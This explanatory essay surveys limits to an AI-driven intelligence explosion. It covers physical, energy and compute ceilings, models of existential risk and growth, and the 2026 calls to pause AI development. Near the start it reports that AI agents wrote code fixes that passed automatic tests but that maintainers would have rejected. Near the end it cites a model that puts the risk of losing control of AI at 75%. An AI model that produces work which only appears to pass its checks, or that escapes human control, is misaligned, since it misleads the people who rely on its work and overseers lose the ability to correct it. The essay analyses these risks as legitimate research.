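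Direct evidence shows that quality can lag behind quantity. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of code that recent AI agents wrote to fix problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. So if AI quadruples the number of fixes that pass the tests, the number of acceptable fixes may only double, while maintainers have four times as many to read. Anthropic's figure is more convincing than a count of code written because it counts code that the company accepted. But it doesn't show how much of that code reached a product that people use, or whether the product is any better.

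Evidence of faster discovery should ideally come from outside the AI companies. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. This is a more direct test than a benchmark because people wanted these results for their own sake and the records often predate language models.

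But a burst of discoveries can look like a permanently higher rate. Suppose mathematicians solve five problems a year from a list of 100, and a new AI can solve 30 of the rest. If it solves them all within a year, the yearly total jumps from 5 to about 35, then falls back towards 5 the next year unless a better AI arrives or the solutions open up new problems. Counts of security flaws can also mislead, because they rise when more people search for flaws, even if each search is no more productive than before.

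The case for acceleration is strongest in mathematics, where AI helped to settle several famous problems in the autumn of 2026. Naam adds that computer-checked proofs give AI unlimited examples to practise on. Research on algorithms has some of this advantage, and the better algorithms it produces could also make AI cheaper to train. Drug research neither provides such examples nor makes AI cheaper to train.

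## 2021 to 2026: How far the limits are and what could bind first

AI research can keep speeding up only while there is something left to improve. Since 2021, several researchers have estimated how much improvement is still possible and how soon compound growth would use it up.

### Several economies per atom

*This Can't Go On* (Karnofsky, 2021) considers an economy that grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent pace of rich countries. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month in about 20.

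People have farmed for longer than 8,200 years, so growth of a few percent a year can only be a fairly short phase of history. Karnofsky expected this phase to end in stagnation, collapse, or an explosion of growth that quickly runs into the limits.

Some readers replied that value can grow without using more material, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, conceded that this is possible in theory and worked out what it would take. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as the world economy produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy became a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% would reach even this level in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still. (Karnofsky's own figure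 is 9,150 years, because he overstated the number of seconds in a year tenfold. At 2% growth, a tenfold error moves the date by only 116 years.)

This makes ten thousand years of steady growth very hard to believe in, though it doesn't prove that value has a ceiling. In *What is the upper limit of value?*, Manheim and Sandberg (2021) go further and argue that, unless physicists are badly wrong about the basic laws, even value in the broadest sense is finite, because physical beings can place only a finite value on anything. They put that limit far above the limit on economic growth.

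### Energy and waste heat

Energy use would reach its limits much sooner. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy (2022) assumed that energy use grows tenfold each century, or 2.3% a year, which is close to the actual rate over the past hundred years. Growing at that rate from 18 trillion watts, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years and equal the Sun's entire output about 900 years after that.

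Waste heat would become a problem earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can radiate more heat into space only by getting warmer. The table applies Murphy's formula to the same growth.

| Years of growth | Waste heat as a share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1% | 0.6°C |
| 280 | 10% | 6°C |
| 380 | 100% | 48°C |

The Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water after a little more than 400 years, but the warming would be disastrous more than a century before that. Nuclear fusion and power beamed from space would add to this heat. Solar power collected on the ground largely avoids the problem, because the same sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway.

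Murphy uses this to illustrate why the trend must break, not to forecast what will happen. He notes that growth in energy use has already slowed over the past 50 years.

The economy could keep growing after energy use stopped growing if people produced more value with each unit of energy. The energy used per dollar of output already falls by about 1% a year. But Murphy argues that efficiency can't improve for much longer. Electric motors are 80% to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

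The remaining source of growth is services that need hardly any energy or materials. Murphy supposes that physical goods make up half the economy when energy use stops growing. If the economy still grows tenfold each century, their share falls to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing compared with incomes. He finds this absurd, because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

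His objection would apply later than he implies. In a world of eight billion people, someone with an average income could afford the whole supply only after about 960 years of such growth, although very rich people could afford it much sooner. And if people bid up the price of scarce land and energy as they get richer, the physical share would stop falling long before then.

In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) tried to settle the dispute by combining simple models of the economy and of waste heat. They found that, across a plausible range of assumptions, waste heat either limits growth within a few hundred years or never does. Faster population growth can delay the limit, because more people produce more innovation, but slower population growth can delay it too. The physics of waste heat is therefore much more certain than any estimate of when it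 would stop economic growth.

### How much room AI has left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) made a similar estimate for AI in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They measured the room left for progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute and described the result as a rough research note.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left | Basis of the estimate |
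|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | About 6 | Comparison with Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | More electricity for AI and more solar power |
| Chip production using the Sun's whole output | 9 more | Solar power collected in space |

Together these come to 33 orders of magnitude, or 24 without solar power from space.

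The software estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, Davidson and his colleagues guessed that training it would take 10^29 operations, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in a computer is as useful as one in the brain, AI training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, which leaves room for software to improve by five orders of magnitude.

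They then add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. This gives a range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with 13 in the middle, so the ends differ by a factor of 100 million. The part added for learning more efficiently than the brain is the larger part of the estimate and the more speculative, since nobody has built a system that does this.

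The chip estimate has a firmer basis. Under Landauer's limit, a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. Davidson and his colleagues assume that one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, so a joule could power about 3 × 10^19 operations. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for a 6.5 order-of-magnitude improvement.

The figure of ten bits is a guess. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses eight bits, and the researchers allow a little extra for the steps in between. But an ordinary multiplying circuit contains hundreds of logic gates, many of which lose information. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, only 4.5 orders of magnitude of improvement would remain. Reversible computing, however, could raise the limit. For today's kind of chip, the researchers cite an estimate by Epoch AI that leaves room for only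 a 200-fold improvement.

For chip production, they estimate that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold. They also suppose that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. If the economy uses 18 trillion watts, as Murphy reports, that supply would equal almost a third of the sunlight reaching the planet, or roughly what falls on land. Capturing it would require covering every continent with perfect solar panels, so the practical limit must be lower.

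These distances look much shorter at the current pace of AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as software becomes three times as efficient, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, and companies spend 2.5 times as much on hardware. At these rates, software would reach its limit in 27 years and chip technology in 34. Chip production on Earth would reach its limit in 13 years, if spending is a rough measure of how many chips companies build. But spending would have to rise 100,000-fold in those 13 years, which an economy like today's couldn't afford.

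### Robots that build robots

An "industrial explosion" is one way the economy might grow that fast. In this scenario, AI first directs human workers. Better instructions might make each worker twice as productive, better management might make firms three times as productive, and twice as many people might do manual work because AI had taken over office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. Later, robots take over all physical work, including building more robots. Finally, engineers design much smaller machines, which can copy themselves faster.

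Proponents estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. American manufacturers own roughly $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and add about $2.6 trillion of value each year. If they made only more factories, they could duplicate what they own in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that to about one. A second estimate, based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of building it, is also about a year.

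Both estimates assume that robots can already do every physical task. They also treat a dollar's worth of trucks as equal to a dollar's worth of chip-making machines. In practice a factory needs particular machines from other factories, so the machine that takes longest to build would set the pace.

If the estimates are right, the explosion would still reach the Earth's limits within decades. Manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each used as much power as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10^14 of them. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. But industries usually cut their costs as they gain experience. If the cost of a robot, and with it the doubling time, halved after every three doublings, the expansion would take six years.

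By the end of those six years, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a day. Rats, which are complex enough to be a rough comparison, take about six weeks to double their population in good conditions. If robots could never double faster than that, the expansion would take just under eight years instead of six. Slower learning would add more time. If the doubling time halved only after every five doublings, the expansion would take about ten years, even with no minimum doubling time.

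### Growth of 15% a year

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) asked what would happen if the world's energy use grew as fast as AI's. Energy use growing at rate r reaches a fixed limit after a time k/r, where k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that limit to today's use. Waste heat would bring the Earth to the boiling point of water at 22,000 times today's energy use, so k is about 10 for this limit.

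| Limit | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 910 | 61 |
| Waste heat boils water at the surface | 1,000 | 67 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 204 |

When energy use grows exponentially, the time a fuel supply lasts rises only with the logarithm of its size, so even an enormous supply adds little time. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a fuel for nuclear fusion, to last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If energy use grew 15% a year, it would last 147 years.

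The arithmetic is correct, but Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% from the recent growth of data centres and apply it to all the energy that people use. Data centres consume about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a sixth of the energy supply. If only data centres' energy use grew by 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to match the world's present energy use, so the boiling point would be more than 100 years away instead of 67. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute the 1.5% to AI, but Davidson and colleagues give a similar figure for all data centres and estimate that AI accounts for only a tenth to a fifth of it.

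Constant growth is an even weaker assumption. The 15% rate covers five years, and the calculation extends it for generations. A small industry can grow that fast by taking electricity, money and workers from the rest of the economy, but as it gets larger, there is less left for it to take. Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why growth might slow, including higher energy prices and more efficient chips, but leave them out of the 67-year calculation. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper calls solar collection in space "the obvious next step". The calculation is better evidence that 15% growth can't last than that the Earth's energy limits are near.

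### What could stop growth sooner

Money may limit the growth of AI long before sunlight does. If companies spent half a percent of world output on AI hardware and that spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed world output in less than six years. AI can keep growing at this pace for long only if it makes the economy grow much faster, or if better software reduces the need for new hardware.

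A similar calculation applies to electricity. If AI's electricity use doubled every year, the hundredfold increase that Davidson and his colleagues allow would take less than seven years. After that, AI could use more power only as fast as people built new power stations. The world's electricity supply has recently grown by about 3% a year. Companies hope to avoid this limit by putting data centres in orbit, and SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch some. Genewein and his colleagues warn that frequent launches could damage the ozone layer and that crowded orbits could cause chains of collisions.

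Adding chips also doesn't always increase computing power proportionally, because chips in large systems may spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Faster processors don't shorten that wait.

Training data may run short even if electricity and chips don't. According to one estimate that Nachtrieb and Smith cite, companies could use up the supply of good human-written text by 2032. AI can generate more, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. Companies get better results by having an AI attempt a problem many times and keeping only the attempts that pass a check, which works well in mathematics and programming.

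For other skills, the data may not exist yet. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a disagreement about this between Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI. Reed argues that AI research depends on practical knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to run a huge computing cluster or manufacture chips. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, companies would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects many such delays to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

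Davidson answers that AI can come to need less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed. AI companies also spend billions a year on data, and he expects that "the market economy will find a way". The teenager is good evidence that more efficient learning is possible, but 20 hours understates the experience involved, because a new driver has already spent about sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The example also doesn't show how soon researchers will discover a method that efficient.

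A related worry is that AI learns mainly from ideas people already have. Genewein and his colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They doubt that it could arrive at general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation. A large group of AI systems might get further than one, but slow physical experiments would still limit how fast the group could test new concepts.

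Developers also need to know whether each new model is better than the last. No good general test exists for work beyond human ability, so self-improvement could stall because nobody can tell which changes help.

A shortage of researchers seems less likely to stop progress. Genewein and his colleagues estimate that a company using AI systems as researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by moving computers from other work, although experiments would need the same computers. Chip makers took decades to expand their research effort by a similar factor.

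The time needed for each generation of AI would slow growth but not necessarily stop it. A software limit thirteen orders of magnitude away is about 43 doublings away. If each model doubled the efficiency of the last and took three months to train, AI would reach that limit in about 11 years.

### Ord's six ceilings

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop an intelligence explosion.

| Ceiling | Why it might stop progress |
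|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it is slow |
| The type of chip | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limit |
| The type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far below the best possible method |
| Training data | Some skills have left too little data to learn from |
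| The starting AI | Its own flaws may stop improvement before any other ceiling does |

The first two limits come from logic and physics, so no inventor can remove them. The next three depend on present methods, and AI might help researchers find better ones. For example, an AI at the ceiling for neural networks might be able to design their replacement. But if the starting AI is too flawed, it may never get that far, so two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels.

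Ord also suggests that a system's own size and complexity might slow it down. A codebase that AI has rewritten a thousand times could become so tangled that each improvement breaks something else.

Physics leaves room for 33 orders of magnitude of improvement, but that is little guide to how much of it people will use. Fuel costs and noise have kept airliners from flying any faster than they did in the 1960s, at less than a millionth of the speed of light. AI could stall in the same way, at a level set by electricity prices or missing data. Even if effective compute stalled after rising by only three of the 33 orders of magnitude, a company could run a thousand copies of an AI system for what one costs today.

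## 2019 to 2026: Self-destruction and restraint as limits

People could destroy themselves long before technology reaches its physical limits, or decide to stop short of those limits. Since 2019 philosophers and economists have studied whether faster progress makes self-destruction more likely. By 2026 some developers of the most advanced AI were publicly asking for ways to slow its development.

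### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mildly harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care.

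His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. But the physicist Leo Szilard couldn't have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have discovered the same method. Governments could have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but probably only after extortionists or curious people had destroyed a few cities.

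Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

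This limit is conditional because a world with far stronger policing and global governance could survive a black ball, though the surveillance this requires would give governments a dangerous power of their own. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that the urn makes the future look more fixed than it is. People have some choice about what they research, and an early enough defence can turn a black ball grey.

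Bostrom gives no probability for each draw. Suppose every important advance carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if people make ten such advances every year, and the chance if they start at ten a year and double that rate every decade.

| Years | Ten advances a year | Yearly number doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 13% |
| 30 | 26% | 64% |
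| 50 | 39% | 99% |

Acceleration brings the danger sooner, but it doesn't make any single advance more dangerous. The risk after 1,000 advances is 63% whether the pace is steady or accelerating. People reach 1,000 advances after 100 years at the steady pace and after 30 years at the accelerating one.

The result depends heavily on assuming that every advance is equally dangerous. If each advance were 1% less dangerous than the one before, the total risk would never exceed 10%, however many advances people made.

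### When faster growth is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can make long-term survival more likely. They separate the risk of developing a technology from the risk of living with it. Nuclear arsenals, for instance, pose some danger every year even if nobody invents anything new.

Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous period with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, after which better technology makes it safe. If the period lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is 37%. If people develop technology twice as fast and get through in 50 years, the chance is 61%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because a constant yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 would mostly make people live through the nuclear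 standoffs again.

They also explain why the danger might end. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety. As a result, risk rises at first and later falls. In their illustrative simulation, which starts in 1949, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving forever from now on is 65%. Suddenly jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

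The argument requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. This requirement matters for AI, which may speed up software research long before it speeds up legislation or the construction of secure laboratories.

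They also assume that governments choose the best policy, at least eventually. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier version argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear doesn't go away as they get richer.

Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, doubted that people should hurry if the peak of danger is still ahead and very high. In the model they should, because hurrying also shortens their time at the peak. But if hardly anyone could survive the peak at any speed, hurrying would mainly shorten the safer period before it.

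If the risk comes from making each advance, as in the urn example, speed doesn't change the total risk. Speed does matter if experiments become more dangerous when people run many at once. There may then be a safest growth rate, above which faster growth adds to the danger, according to a passage from a newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say this rate is typically above zero and could easily be high. So their work is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI in particular.

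### How much risk is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones asked how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. He assumed it raises consumption by 10% a year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using the AI. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, which is more than the gain, so they should stop at once.

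As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to their consumption. With a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption instead of six. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
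|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount to a person's wellbeing, so the prospect of a singularity barely changes the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when risk aversion is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

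Jones found, however, that people might reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, because the benefit is then in years of life rather than consumption. He says he made up the risks of 1% and 2%, and the best decision can change from 40 years of AI to none between them, so no one can use the model to decide when to stop. It does show that the promise of enormous wealth is a poor reason to accept a large risk of extinction.

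### Vinge's case that nobody can stop

All these calculations assume that someone can choose the pace. Vinge argued in 1993 that no one can, because human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology make the singularity inevitable. In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought people could still influence the outcome by setting the starting conditions.

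The history of nuclear weapons provides evidence for both sides. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but continued after Germany's defeat. Yet Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and that nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Advanced AI is closer to real nuclear weapons than to the easily made ones Bostrom imagined, because companies need huge numbers of specialised chips to train it, and inspectors can detect large data centres. But this may not last. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for 168 hours. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, with the help of an AI agent, trained a model about as capable on eight newer chips in one hour and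 39 minutes. The chip time needed fell about 400-fold in seven years. If it fell at the same rate for today's largest models, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 250 by 2033.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If so, the leader could pause alone for about a year without losing its lead, which is more time than Vinge's argument suggests. A longer pause would need its rivals to agree.

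### The calls for restraint in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The call could be self-interested, since any market leader would like its competitors to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay of 12 September, urging the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He also wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an idea OpenAI's Sam Altman supported.

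The warning that followed on 28 September is harder to dismiss as one company's strategy, because the people who wrote it included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the foundation for modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. As Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they thought AI that automates its own development might compress a year of progress into weeks. They considered this far from certain, since scarce computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. They asked governments to require reports of dangerous incidents and to prepare ways of pausing some AI work before they are needed. They warned that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins.

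OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own training in 2026. This is evidence against the strongest form of Vinge's claim, because both companies gave up some speed while competing with rivals. But a pause by one company leaves its rivals free to continue, and the American government did not require the others to join. ETV Bharat reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

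Anthropic's pace also seems to support Vinge. METR found in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's call. The finding is a poor test of that call because the acceleration began in late 2025 and METR's study ended less than seven weeks after his essay. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders may not welcome a slowdown.

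### The case for seeking no limit

Effective accelerationism, a movement that has become popular in Silicon Valley, rejects restraint altogether. According to O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who criticise the movement in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, its supporters believe that everything good comes from growth, that human wants are infinite and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society. They want intelligence and energy use to drive each other "to infinity".

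Physics rules out infinite energy use, but the movement has a better argument, which is that delay does harm. When people slow down medical research, patients die whom a faster society would have cured. Jones's exception for longer lives supports this argument, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that standing still is dangerous too.

The main reply is that companies don't pay for the risks they impose on everyone else. In Jones's example, people should stop using the AI if the yearly risk is 2%. But a company's owners collect a large part of the profits and are only a tiny part of the population that would die, so they may gain by continuing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related point about the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto opposed slowing AI. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because richer societies regulate dangerous technology more strictly, so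 the model doesn't support growth without regulation.

O'Neill and colleagues want to give up economic growth as a goal in rich countries, limit the use of resources and adopt technologies selectively. They deny that technological change is inevitable. Their proposal would have to avoid leaving the world with its present weapons and no better defences, because even a constant 0.1% annual risk of self-destruction leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

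### Whether a slowdown only postpones the explosion

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but not stop it. If an intelligence explosion starts once AI reaches a certain level, halving the rate of progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Smith considers this a small gain for anyone who expects the explosion to be a catastrophe. He thinks slowing down could help if progress stays steady, but that safety research would fall behind at once if AI suddenly began improving much faster.

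In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and in the AI Futures Project's worked example, the risk of losing control of AI during that time is 75%.

Smith is right about delay on its own. In Gan's model, slowing down doesn't make each new advance less dangerous, and it gives people more months of living with dangerous systems. A pause could also delay the work by less than the length of the pause. Computing power quadruples each year in the model, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If a company paused for a year and then returned to its usual share of research, the remaining work would take about 11 months instead of 18, so the company would finish only five months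 later than without the pause.

The result changes if the company spends the year on safety research and afterwards uses only enough computing power to follow the original timetable. In Gan's main scenario, the danger halves every 2.9 months when the company puts all its computing power into safety. The table shows the effect of a one-year pause at this rate and at slower ones, excluding the risk during the pause.

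| Time for safety research to halve the danger | Risk of catastrophe after the pause |
|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 8% |
| 5.8 months | 28% |
| 14.5 months | 54% |
| Never | 75% |

So a slowdown can do far more than delay the explosion. In the table, Gan assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will protect people equally well from much more capable ones, which Smith doubts. Gan also takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger. A government would have to choose the length of a pause without knowing which row of the table applied.
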